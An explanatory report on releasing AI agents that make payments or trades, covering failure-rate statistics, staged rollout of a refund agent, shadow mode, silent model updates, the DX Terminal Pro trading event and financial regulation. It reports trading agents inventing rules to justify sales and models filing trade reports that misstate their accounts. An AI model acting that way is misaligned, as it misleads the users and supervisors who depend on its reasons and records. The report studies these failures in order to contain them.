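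An early mistake can cause later ones. Wang and colleagues cite a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Harder tasks could explain both the first failure and the later ones. An experiment they describe is better evidence. Researchers put wrong outputs into a model's history, and its later accuracy fell.

To show how much repair matters, Wang and colleagues use a simple model with invented rates. At each step, a correct run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without repairs, about 10% of runs last 100 steps without failing for good. If each step also has a 25% chance of repairing an existing error, about 60% do.

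One analysis covered 95 failed runs from six systems. In 72% of them, the agents had received evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. We can't use these figures to estimate how often agents recover, because the sample excluded runs in which they recovered and succeeded. The percentages also depend on labels assigned by a language model.

The shop can reduce the problem by giving the model fewer steps. If ordinary code correctly handled 17 of the 20, the model would get all three remaining steps right 97% of the time. Any repair also has to happen before the payment.

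### What a test with no failures shows

Suppose the agent handles *n* test requests without one wrong payment. The true failure rate, *p*, could still be above zero. If the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0

For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so

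p ≈ 3/n

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule to surgeons who report no complications and suggested using it when there are more than 30 patients.

If the agent makes no wrong payments in 3,000 refund tests, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.1%. At 2,000 requests a day, that rate would mean two wrong refunds a day, or up to $400 at the $200 limit. The true rate may be much lower, but 3,000 tests are too few to show that. If the agent makes one wrong payment, the shop needs about 4,750 tests in total to get the same bound. If the developers then fix the fault, the count starts again from zero, because the earlier tests were of a different version.

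The 3,000 tests also have to be independent. Suppose the developers took 100 real complaints and had a model reword each one 30 times. If every rewording gets the same result as its original, the shop has only 100 independent tests, and the bound rises to about 3%, or 60 wrong refunds a day. Usually the rewordings will be only partly alike. A common approximation for the number of independent tests is

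n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where *m* is the number of rewordings per complaint and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 to 1. With ρ = 0.2, the 3,000 tests are worth about 440, and the bound is about 0.7%, or 14 wrong refunds a day.

The tests have to be representative as well. A random sample of last year's complaints can't include a trick that customers discover next month.

### Repeating the same task

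The shop can run one complaint many times to see whether the agent handles it consistently, though this won't reveal much about other complaints. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure of consistency called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at a task. The best agents tested succeeded on fewer than half the tasks, and they succeeded in all eight attempts on fewer than 25% of the retail tasks.

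*WRIT* (2026) gives the usual formula for estimating pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* trials, pass^k is the number of ways to choose *k* successes divided by the number of ways to choose any *k* trials. For an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials, pass^4 is 70 ÷ 210, or 33%. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. Here pass@4 is 100%, because only two trials failed and any four must therefore include a success. Pass@k is misleading for an agent that makes payments because, as *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) points out, an agent whose calls have side effects can't retry them without consequences.

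In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 507 simulated business tasks, including refunds, with 20 attempts at each task. They checked the final state of the databases, so an extra or missing change counted as a failure. *GRADUS* (2026) reports results for slightly older models on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench.

| Test | Model | Average success | Success in every attempt |
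|---|---|---|---|
| Business tasks, 20 attempts | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| | Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| | Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |
| τ²-bench, 3 attempts | Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 82% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 86% | 76% |

If Claude Opus 5 had the same 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would almost never succeed 20 times in a row (0.665²⁰ is about 0.03%). It succeeded 20 times in a row on nearly half the tasks, so most of its failures must be concentrated in the others. An operator can therefore find the difficult kinds of request and send them to staff. This is harder with Qwen because its failures are spread more widely.

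The size of the drop depends on the number of attempts and the tasks, so results from different tests aren't directly comparable. In APIFlow-Bench, the leading models' rate of success in all five attempts was only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points below their average success rate, while the gap for GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, was 26.3 points. Models can also rank differently by consistency. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of software engineering, Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 tasks at least once and 9 in all five runs, while GPT-6 Astra solved 36 at least once and 15 in all five. The shop would probably prefer GPT-6 Astra's pattern.

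Consistency has improved slowly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* compared 15 models released over the 24 months up to mid-2026 and found moderate gains in reliability on customer service and almost none on general research tasks. The shop has to measure its own agent because these figures don't estimate its losses. Many failed tasks would be refusals or incomplete work rather than wrong payments.

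### Five stages

The shop can collect that evidence while gradually increasing what the agent may do. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that maintain computer systems, recommends starting with actions that are frequent, reversible and easy to test. A possible plan for the refund agent, with invented thresholds, is:

| Stage | Evidence needed to enter | Duration | Stop if | Fall back to |
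|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of old requests | The fault tests pass | 3,000 requests that developers haven't seen | The agent proposes a payment to the wrong person | Development, then a fresh set of requests |
| Shadow mode | No wrong payments in the replay | Two weeks, including a sale if possible | Wrong proposals exceed 0.1%, or one is serious | Replay |
| Approval of every action | Shadow results within the limit, and reviewers who catch planted errors | 30 days, at 100 requests a day | The same, or reviewers start missing planted errors | Shadow mode |
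| Small live limits | 3,000 proposals with no wrong payment, before corrections by reviewers | 60 days, at 100 requests a day, $50 a refund and $2,000 a day | One serious error, or four wrong payments in 1,000 requests | Approval of every action |
| Wider limits | No stop in the previous stage, and a successful drill | At least 30 days at each new limit | The same | The previous limit |

In the third stage, the shop should count all the agent's wrong proposals, including those reviewers catch. If it counted only the wrong refunds that remain after review, good reviewers would make a bad agent look accurate. One hundred requests a day is 5% of the total. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes a similar starting point, with new versions handling 1% to 5% of traffic.

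During the small-limit stage, staff should check every payment on the next working day. The agent could then wrongly pay at most about $2,000 on a weekday, or $6,000 over a weekend, before anyone checks. The stage lasts 60 days because some errors will show up only in complaints or the monthly accounts.

The rule uses four wrong payments because, if the true rate were 0.1%, 1,000 requests would contain one on average and four or more only about 2% of the time. The shop should write such rules down before the stage starts. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that someone needs explicit authority to stop the trial, and that if the agent changes during the trial, the new version should normally count as a new candidate.

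Success with refunds under $50 is weak evidence that the system will handle $200 refunds well, since expensive orders may attract different complaints and more fraud. Each new limit therefore needs its own period of close checking.

Before widening the limits, the shop also has to decide which requests still go to staff, and accuracy alone isn't enough to decide that. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that audit medical records. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%, but to reach a 76% target for the agent and reviewers together, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet's. The difference comes from how well each agent's stated confidence identifies its mistakes. Chatrath and colleagues chose the review rule on one set of cases, then tested it unchanged on another. The shop should do the same, because a rule will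 look better on the requests used to design it.

### What shadow mode can and can't show

In *shadow mode*, the agent runs on live inputs while the shop's code records its proposed actions without executing them. Staff still handle every request. This exposes the agent to current complaints, unusual orders and realistic timing. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested updates to embodied agents, the kind that control robots, and found that isolated tests caught 60% of the detected faults and shadow mode caught the other 40%. The proportions may be quite different for refunds, but the study is a good reason not to skip this stage.

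When the agent and an employee disagree, either could be wrong, so somebody has to judge each case. If they disagree on 5% of requests, that means 100 cases a day. The shop should also check a sample of agreements, because both may have missed the same thing.

Shadow mode can't show how the world responds to the agent's actions, because nothing outside the shop ever receives them:

- The payment company never gets the request, so it can't time out or pay twice.
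- Customers never read the agent's replies, so they can't misunderstand them or learn which complaints produce money.
- The order database doesn't change, so the agent's later steps depend on an imagined result.

The agent's conversation with a customer can also diverge from the employee's. Suppose the agent would have asked for a photograph, but the employee paid immediately and the customer left. We don't know what the customer would have sent, so we can't tell from the record whether the agent would have paid. Replay has the same problem. Chatrath and colleagues note more generally that saved runs are enough when a person only accepts or rejects the finished result, but not when the intervention changes what happens next.

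### Changes that require a new decision

*Reauthorisation* is a new release decision required after a change to the model, prompt, tools, permissions or use. The shop tested a particular combination of these, so its evidence applies only to that combination. Hsu and colleagues sort changes into those that cancel an approval, those that need partial retesting and those that don't matter. For the refund agent, this could mean:

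| Change | What the shop should do |
|---|---|
| A different model or new sampling settings | Repeat replay and shadow mode, then restart at small limits |
| New wording in the prompt or returns policy | Run the regression tests, then return to small limits for a week |
| A new tool, such as one that changes delivery addresses | Go through all five stages for requests that could use it |
| A higher limit, or customers in a new country | Start the new cases at small limits |
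| An edit to the policy check | Repeat the code and fault tests before using it |
| A lower limit | Record the change |

Hsu and colleagues also list a new owner and the removal of an important control among the changes that normally cancel an approval. Their approvals expire on a set date too. This makes sense even if the shop changes nothing, because its customers and the tricks they try will change.

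Going through every stage takes more than three months, and providers release new models more often than that. The shop can keep using the old version while the new one runs in shadow mode. It should avoid changing the model and prompt together, because a new error could then come from either. *AI Assurance* (2026) describes this as the riskiest kind of update.

A provider can also change the model without telling anyone. Many model names are aliases that point to whichever version the provider currently recommends. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name `deepseek-chat` while replacing the model behind it. The shop should use a dated version that the provider promises not to replace. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that five of nine providers documented such versions. None of the nine published enough information for an outsider to confirm that the provider was serving the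 model it had evaluated.

Even a fixed version may run on different software or hardware. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that detected model changes as small as one step of further training by tracking the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. Only some providers share those probabilities, so the shop also needs to test the agent's behaviour regularly.

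### Choosing regression tests

A *regression test* checks whether something that worked before a change still works after it. *RADE* (2026) recommends a permanent set of tests plus a fresh set for each update. The shop's permanent set should include:

- every serious mistake the agent has made, including those in shadow mode
- cases on each side of every rule, such as refunds of $200 and $200.01
- known manipulation attempts and the fault tests
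- a random sample of ordinary requests, which is the only part that can estimate an overall rate.

Developers can draw a fresh set of test cases from last week's complaints. Without one, they may gradually adjust the prompt until it works only on the permanent tests.

RADE also suggests measuring the share of requests for which the old and new versions choose different outcomes, such as paying, refusing or referring to staff. A difference may be an improvement, so somebody has to read those cases. The measure also misses changes that leave the outcome the same, such as paying $60 instead of $30.

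Some differences will be ordinary variation. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that code written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed a security test one day and failed it the next, and interprets this as a sign of a silent change. One failure is weak evidence of that, because the same model can produce different code each time. The shop should therefore run the old version twice. If 3% of outcomes differ between those runs and 8% differ between versions, the update has probably changed something.

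The same comparison works as a daily check for silent updates. Suppose the agent repeats 200 old requests each day, and 3% of outcomes normally differ from the saved ones. An alarm at 14 or more differences would go off by chance about once a year. If an update raised the rate to 8%, the alarm would go off on about three days in four. The check would usually miss a change that affected one request in a thousand, so the shop still has to check live payments.

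### Failures too rare to test for

A serious objection to this measurement is that the worst failures may be too rare for any practical test to reveal. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million requests, the shop would need about three million tests without one. At 2,000 requests a day, that would take just over four years, and the model would be obsolete long before then.

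Engineers recognised this problem well before language models. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistically verifying such software would require far too much testing. Littlewood likewise found in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels anyone can scientifically justify are fairly modest. Demonstrating aviation's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours through statistical testing would take three billion error-free hours, or more than 340,000 years.

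Adding a second model as a checker doesn't solve the problem, because both models can fail on the same complaint. If the agent makes a dangerous proposal in 1% of cases and the checker misses 1% of dangerous proposals, the combined failure rate is 0.01% only if the two fail independently. If their failures overlap, it could be as high as 1%.

The objection is correct about testing, but it matters less for refunds because the shop has capped the loss. With a limit of $4,000 an hour and detection within two hours, even an unforeseen failure would cost at most $8,000 in wrongful payments. The shop doesn't have to show that such a failure happens less than once in a million requests, only that it could afford one. This depends on the code that enforces the limit, which could have faults. But that code is short enough for someone to read every line and test every branch, which nobody can do with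 a language model.

No such cap exists for an action like revealing a customer's address to a violent former partner. Testing the model can't make that risk acceptably small, so ordinary code has to keep other customers' addresses out of the agent's context entirely. Staff should handle any task that requires those addresses. A supplier that claims its model would reveal an address less than once in a million requests needs about three million independent tests without a failure to support that claim.

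## Trading with real money

A wrong refund costs the shop a fixed amount, so a limit on payments also limits the loss, but a trade that goes through exactly as ordered can keep losing money for weeks. Barton and colleagues ran 3,505 trading agents exposed to this risk during DX Terminal Pro, a 21-day event in which each user funded one agent with real ether (ETH), a cryptocurrency.

The agents all used one model, Qwen3-235B, and could trade only 12 memecoins. The software gave the model fresh information 12 to 15 times an hour and each time required exactly one tool call: buy, sell or observe (do nothing). Users set a strategy and could pause their agent, but they couldn't pick individual trades. The agents traded about $20 million in total and paid 2.3% of each trade in fees, or roughly $460,000 across the event. An agent that bought a coin and sold it at the same price therefore lost about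 4.5% of the money it put in.

### From a user's setting to a settled trade

Suppose a user funds an agent with 1 ETH, limits each trade to 20% of the available ETH, and adds the strategy "never sell FEET" (FEET was one of the coins).

1. The user saves these settings on a blockchain, a shared public record.
2. Before each call to the model, the operator's code reads the latest settings and adds them to the context, along with prices, the user's holdings and the agent's recent decisions.
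3. The model produces a tool call, such as buying a coin with 15% of the available ETH.
4. Ordinary code checks the call and rejects it if it is malformed or breaks a limit.
5. The code submits an accepted trade to the user's vault, a program on the blockchain that holds the user's money.
6. The trade settles, meaning that the blockchain carries it out and records it. The operator's log links the result to the settings, context, output and checks.

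The model could ignore some of the settings but not others:

| Setting | What applied it | If the model ignored it |
|---|---|---|
| Five sliders, including trading activity and trade size | The prompt | The trade could still go ahead |
| A written strategy, such as "never sell FEET" | The prompt | The trade could still go ahead |
| The largest share of available ETH in one trade | Code | The trade failed the check |
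| The largest acceptable gap between the expected price and the actual one | Code | The trade failed the check |
| The list of coins | Code | The trade failed the check |
| The ban on withdrawing money or changing settings | The agent's permissions | The agent had no way to do it |

A user could easily mistake the prompt instruction "never sell FEET" for a guarantee. Code could have enforced it, because a sell call names the coin. A strategy like "beat the market" has to stay in the prompt because nobody can write code to check trades against it.

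*The New Quant* (Fu, 2025), a survey of language models in finance, recommends separating an agent's research from the code that sends its orders. DX Terminal Pro largely did this, but it limited the size of each trade without limiting total trading. At 5%, the tightest setting, an agent that bought something in each of 14 rounds could spend about half its ETH in an hour (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%). An agent that bought and sold with all its money would lose 37% of it to fees after ten round trips, even if prices never moved and every trade was valid. The prompt told agents to wait about 40 minutes before rebuying a coin they had sold, but the code didn't enforce this.

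The vault was the firmest limit on losses. The agent could only swap what the vault held and couldn't borrow, so a user could lose their whole deposit but no more.

### Tests before launch

Barton and colleagues wrote 24 versions of the prompt in about three weeks. They typically ran about 2,000 test agents for many rounds, looked for a recurring fault, made a small change and measured again. They also replayed 3,000 saved situations, so that two versions of the prompt faced the same prices and holdings. To find out why agents acted, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 classify 4,900 samples of written reasoning.

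| Problem | Main change to the prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents cited invented rules when selling | Removed wording that sounded like law, and banned made-up rules and thresholds | 57% of decisions to sell | 3% |
| Agents didn't trade because of fees | Described the fee beside typical daily price changes | 32.5% of decisions not to trade | Below 10% |
| Agents misread a coin's elimination | Explained the payout before the price crash | 42.9% of capital deployed | 78.0% |

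The last problem came from an unusual rule under which the organisers periodically eliminated the coin with the lowest market value and compensated its holders. When a coin called DOGPANTS faced elimination, its price crashed and the test agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours, although holding it could have paid more. The prompt had drawn the agents' attention to the crash, so they treated it as a reason to sell.

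The cleanest comparison is between two versions of the prompt that both contained the sentence "Every trade costs 2.3% in fees." When it was in the eighth paragraph, 3% of reasoning samples mentioned fees. In the next version it was in the first paragraph, and 74% did. The model and the market were the same. An operator that reorders a prompt without changing its wording should therefore test it as a new version.

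Numbers in the prompt also had unintended effects. The developers gave agents a minimum percentage of rounds to spend observing, based on the user's trading activity setting, and the model treated these minimums as targets. Agents on the highest setting, 5, traded in only 8.3% of rounds, compared with 10.7% on setting 3 and 12.9% on setting 4. Replacing the percentages with comparative wording restored the intended order.

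These tests are good evidence that small edits change how agents behave, but weaker evidence that the edits helped users. Putting 78% of someone's money into memecoins instead of 43% is an improvement only if the coins were worth buying. The labels for invented rules and fees were assigned by a model. Even if an agent's reasoning no longer mentions an invented rule, it may still lead to a bad sale. As in shadow mode, nobody in a replayed market reacts to the agent's trades.

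### What the 99.9% settlement figure counts

Barton and colleagues report that 99.9% of valid submitted trades settled. This figure excludes malformed outputs and trades that failed the policy check. They count these rejected outputs separately and don't publish the number. Suppose agents attempt 1,000 trades, the checks reject 100, and 899 of the other 900 settle. The settlement rate would be 99.9%, but only 89.9% of the attempted trades would have settled.

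A rejection often means the check worked. But a user whose agent needs to sell during a crash is no better off if the sale fails a check than if it fails on the blockchain. An operator should report how often trades fail in each way and why checks reject them.

The paper also reports a second 99.9% figure, from an internal test of whether models could construct a correct swap. Claude 4 scored 87% in May 2025 and Claude 4.6 scored 96% in March 2026. Adding checks, retry rules and a better prompt raised the score to 99.9%. That test used different models from the live event, so it doesn't confirm the settlement figure.

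Neither figure measures whether a trade was wise. If the DOGPANTS sales had happened in the live event, each one that settled would have counted as a success. In every active group, most owners didn't finish in profit after fees. The highest share was 41%, among the 87 owners who never used the chat feature but actively adjusted their settings. This doesn't prove that the agents traded badly, since the coins may have fallen. To judge that, we would need a comparison with people who bought the same coins and held them.

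### Why the agents bought together

On the third day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents (45%) bought FEET within one hour. The agents didn't communicate with each other, but they read the same market data, and each purchase raised the trading volume and price momentum that the next agents saw. Barton and colleagues call this kind of imitation herding. They don't isolate its cause, but think the shared model, prompt and data probably amplified it.

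A check on each trade can't prevent herding. Coins like these trade against a pool, which is a shared stock of ETH and coins. In the simplest kind of pool, the price is proportional to the square of the amount of ETH in it. Suppose a pool holds 500 ETH and an agent spends 0.05 ETH on the coin. Ignoring fees, the price rises by

(500.05 ÷ 500)² − 1 ≈ 0.02%

If 1,544 agents each do this, they add 77.2 ETH, and the price rises by

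(577.2 ÷ 500)² − 1 ≈ 33%

The last buyers pay a third more than the first, although every purchase looked harmless when the code checked it.

The operator can see what all its agents are doing, so it could limit their total purchases of one coin in any ten-minute period. The hard limits that Barton and colleagues describe apply only to a single trade or vault. A total limit would block some users because of what other people's agents did. Such a limit would be safer for purchases than for sales, because a limit on sales could trap users in a coin whose price is falling.

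The study's two other measures of crowd behaviour are weaker evidence than they seem. Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 sell cascades, in which at least 10 agents sold the same coin within 10 minutes. But if half of the event's roughly 300,000 blockchain actions were sales, spread evenly over 21 days and 12 coins, there would be about four sales of each coin every 10 minutes anyway, so 10 isn't many. The largest cascade is more convincing, with 438 sales and a median gap of 9.5 seconds between them.

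The other measure suggests the opposite. Barton and colleagues found that 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods when agents were both buying and selling the same coin, which they attribute to users' different settings and holdings. However, this measure would include even a period with 100 purchases and one sale.

### How far to trust the live results

The team that built the system and ran the event also wrote this study, so they had an interest in showing that the system worked. Outsiders can check the trades because the blockchain is public, but the figures about prompts and reasoning come from the operators' own logs.

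The live comparisons weren't randomised either. Users who specified when to sell, or asked for particular changes to their settings, were 4.2 times as likely to finish in profit as those who gave only a vague goal, such as beating the market. Clear instructions may have helped, but the people who wrote them may also have known more about trading. The operator could test this by requiring a randomly chosen half of new users to enter a selling rule.

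Agents' behavior differed widely between slider settings and in the intended order, which strengthens the evidence that the sliders worked. Agents on the lowest activity setting traded in 2.8% of rounds and those on the highest in 16.8%. The trade size slider changed the typical purchase from about 2% of available ETH to about 95%. Barton and colleagues had frozen the prompt and code before the event, so later adjustments can't explain these differences. But this was one model in one small market, and the results may not apply to ordinary shares.

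### Auditing decisions as well as returns

A trader can make money by luck, so profit is a poor test of whether an agent's decisions are reliable. In *AStockArena*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026) audited the decisions themselves. They gave each of 13 models one million yuan in simulated money to trade 10 Chinese technology stocks at real market prices. Each model made three decisions a day from March to June 2026, for a total of 3,198 across all models.

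The audit had eight checks. A *gap* is either a confirmed fault or a case the saved records couldn't settle. The rates are shares of the decision points at which a model traded, and the range covers the 12 models that traded.

| Check | Question | Range of gap rates |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Did the model file a valid report? | 0% to 13.3% |
| Reported trade | Does the report match the change in the account? | 0% to 25.0% |
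| Requested trade | Does the order match that change? | 0% to 22.5% |
| Execution response | Does the trading system's reply match it? | 0% to 17.5% |
| Citations | Did the model cite its sources accurately, without contradicting its trade? | 13.7% to 56.5% |
| Key facts | Did it address the important facts available at the time? | 38.5% to 63.3% |
| Account | Did it describe its holdings and cash correctly? | 0% to 49.0% |
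| Consistency | Can new information or earlier reasons explain its next trade in the same stock? | 0% to 22.5% |

At least one gap appeared at 781 of 1,070 trading points, or 73%. Most of the gaps involved evidence. A model might, for example, buy a stock because revenue had grown and ignore large losses reported in the same document. Two people with finance backgrounds judged the last four checks separately and agreed about 96% of the time, so the labels are fairly consistent. But the benchmark doesn't include human traders for comparison, and a busy professional might also leave important facts out of a short report.

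Claude Opus 4.5 had the best return, 10.84%, with gaps at 68.3% of its trading points. Qwen3 235B always produced a valid report, but at a quarter of its trading points the report didn't match the account. An operator can catch that mismatch with ordinary code that compares the report, the order and the account after every trade.

Newer models may make fewer of these record-keeping errors. Liu and colleagues also ran GPT-6 Sol on the same period and found no execution or account gaps in its 96 trades, but evidence gaps in 42.7% of them. Its investment return is less informative because the model may have seen news from that period in training.

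Liu and colleagues then recalculated each account without the flagged trades. Removing every trade with an evidence gap raised the average return by 8.86 percentage points. Removing the same number of purchases and sales at random raised it by about 5.3 points, so much of the gain came from trading less. The rest of the gain was within the range that random removal could produce. The audit shows which decisions a supervisor would struggle to defend, but it is weak evidence about which ones will lose money.

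More reasoning may not improve a model's trading. Chen and Wang (2026), in *The Price of Thought*, had three fairly small models rank 100 US stocks on 241 days in 2024, and simulated the resulting portfolios. None of nine comparisons between a baseline and a low level of extra reasoning established a worthwhile gain after trading costs. Repeating the same request also produced different portfolios. Many of the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a benefit, but an operator shouldn't loosen trading limits just because the model reasons for longer.

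### Existing rules for automated trading

Financial regulators required limits outside the trading program long before anyone connected a language model to a market. In the US, the main example is the market access rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) applies it to firms with direct access to an exchange, including those that give customers access. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker must have controls reasonably designed to:

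- reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker as a whole, over a preset credit or capital limit
- reject orders with an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates
- comply with the legal requirements that apply before an order goes out.

A broker covered by the US rule must keep direct and exclusive control of the financial limits. It must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. DX Terminal Pro's users could set their maximum trade as high as 100% of available ETH. Such a broker could offer customers a similar setting, but it would also have to enforce its own limits.

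*Market Access Rule*, from the brokerage industry's self-regulator, FINRA, lists digital assets that meet the SEC's definition of a security among the products covered. Whether the rule covers an agent that trades memecoins would therefore depend on the legal status of the coins and of the firm.

European rules follow an algorithm from testing to shutdown. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets these duties for investment firms:

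| When | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
| Before release | Test the algorithm away from the live system, set limits on its orders and positions, and have a person chosen by senior management authorise it |
| Before each order | Block unusual prices, values and sizes, and immediately count every order sent towards the limits |
| After a preset number of repeated executions | Disable the system automatically until a designated employee turns it back on |
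| During trading | Have both the trader and independent risk staff watch in real time, with alerts within five seconds |
| Every year | Test at twice the highest volume of the previous six months |
| In an emergency | Cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately |

A language model that chooses the size or timing of an order would presumably fall under the EU's rules on algorithmic trading. The EU definition covers trading where a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of an order (Regulation Tomorrow, *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, 2026). Adding a human reviewer wouldn't necessarily take the trading outside the rules. JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU* reports that the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) counts trading as algorithmic even when people intervene, if an algorithm sets any such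 parameter.

In February 2026, ESMA issued a briefing on algorithmic trading for national supervisors. It concentrates on pre-trade controls, governance, testing and outsourcing, but also touches on AI because algorithmic traders now use it widely (ESMA, 2026), and discusses how the trading rules interact with the EU's AI Act. The briefing isn't binding, but CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

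Two of the older European duties are hard to meet with a rented language model. The firm must record every material change to its trading software, which it can't do if the provider changes the model without telling the firm. The firm's testing methods must also ensure that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways. No practical number of tests could establish that for a language model, so the firm would have to rely mainly on limits that apply whatever the model produces.

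### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Ordinary software can fail in the same way. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in August 2012 after a technician installed new code on only seven of the eight servers that sent orders. Orders sent to the eighth server activated old code that no longer kept track of how many shares it had traded. The old code turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

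Knight had warnings and limits, but neither stopped orders automatically. One internal system sent staff 97 emails about the fault before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no software stopped orders when the account exceeded it.

Staff then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which activated the old code there as well. An operator that plans to roll back to an earlier version in an emergency should therefore test the rollback in advance. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), the loss nearly bankrupted the firm.

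### After a halt

When Knight stopped sending orders, it still held about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 other companies without owning them, and would have to buy them back. If every price had fallen by 1%, its gains and losses would have mostly cancelled out, leaving a net loss of $3.5 million. If the shares it held had fallen by 1% while the ones it owed rose by 1%, it would have lost $66.5 million without sending another order.

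The emergency stop in the European rules cancels only unexecuted orders. The same regulation therefore requires a plan for managing the orders and positions that remain, and firms must be able to shut down without disrupting the market. After a halt, a trading agent's operator should:

1. Cancel unexecuted orders and wait for confirmation, because some may execute before the cancellation arrives.
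2. Compare its own log with the records of its broker or exchange to find out what it actually holds.
3. Put a named person in charge of the positions, and prevent the agent from trading them.
4. Decide whether to keep each position, sell it or hedge it. Hedging means making another trade that should gain if the position loses.
5. Restart the agent only after fixing the fault and getting a new authorisation.

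Selling everything at once can be expensive. In the simple pool with 500 ETH, someone who sells coins worth 50 ETH at the current price receives only about 45.5 ETH, because the sale pushes the price down. Selling in ten equal parts would bring in about 49.5 ETH if other traders restored the price after each sale, but this takes time, and the price might fall while the seller waits.

DX Terminal Pro's users faced the same choice. They could pause an agent, which left its coins in the vault, or use a separate emergency control to sell them. Barton and colleagues describe daily price changes of 10% to 50% as typical, so $1,000 of coins could gain or lose $100 to $500 in a day while the agent was paused. Selling them would cost $23 in fees, plus any loss from the sale lowering the price. If thousands of users sold at once, that loss could be much larger than the fee.

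The operator should make this decision before the agent starts trading, because it affects how much the agent can safely hold. If a coin can fall by 50% in a day and nobody will be available to sell it until the next morning, a user who can afford to lose $500 shouldn't let the agent hold more than $1,000 of it.

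## What published readiness standards require

A trading firm must follow binding rules before its software sends an order. No regulator has to approve the shop's refund agent, but the shop could measure it against several documents published in 2026. The most detailed are a playbook from the World Economic Forum, guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, and AIUC-1, a private standard that comes with a certificate. *Response to Consultation*, by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), reproduces the AIUC-1 requirements that the company released on 15 July 2026.

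| Document | Evidence required | Who checks it | Binding? | If a requirement fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum playbook | A completed authorisation record, with test results for the released version | The operator's own deployment owner, risk owner and compliance staff | No | The team repeats earlier steps |
| Six-agency guidance | No fixed set; the agencies recommend logs, tests and risk assessments | The operator, with regular outside reviews | No | The operator reduces the agent's autonomy and access |
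| AIUC-1 | Policies, settings, logs and the results of technical tests | An accredited auditor and AIUC itself | Only if a contract requires it | The operator records and tracks a fix |

### The Forum's authorisation profile

The Forum's playbook, written with the consulting firm Capgemini, is based on workshops and interviews with practitioners. It introduces the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP), a document that records what an agent may do in one workflow. A shop that used the same agent for refunds and ordering stock would need two profiles.

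The profile has seven sections, each with a completion test. A short version for the refund agent, with invented details, might be:

| Section | Complete when | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | Managers have approved the purpose, the boundaries, the triggers for referring a case to staff, and a named owner | Handles refunds on the shop's own orders and refers disputes to staff; owner: head of customer support |
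| B. Operating context | The owner has accepted a description of the workflow, systems, data and countries | Order database, returns policy and payment service; customers' purchases; US customers only |
| C. Authority and consequential events | Every action is permitted, conditional or prohibited, and every consequential one has a checkpoint and an approver | Up to $200 to the original card after automatic checks; more with staff approval; never to another card |
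| D. Controls and enforcement | Each limit has a technical control that nobody can bypass in normal operation | The payment service holds the key, applies the $200 and $4,000-an-hour limits, and has an off switch |
| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | Repeatable test results meet thresholds set in advance | Fault tests passed; no wrong payment in 3,000 replayed requests; shadow mode within its limit |
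| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | Alerts work, staff have practised responding, and the log records the released version | Daily match with the payment company's list; staff stop payments within two hours of a problem starting |
| G. Sign-offs and reauthorisation | The required people have signed and set a review date | Operations owner and risk owner; review after six months or any change to the model, prompt, tools, permissions or use |

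The shop would fill this in over three phases, each ending in a gate. At the end of the design phase, Sections A to C are complete, while D and E describe controls and tests that don't exist yet. If the deployment owner and the risk owner approve this draft, engineers can start building, but the agent can't pay anyone yet. Otherwise, the team returns to the earlier steps.

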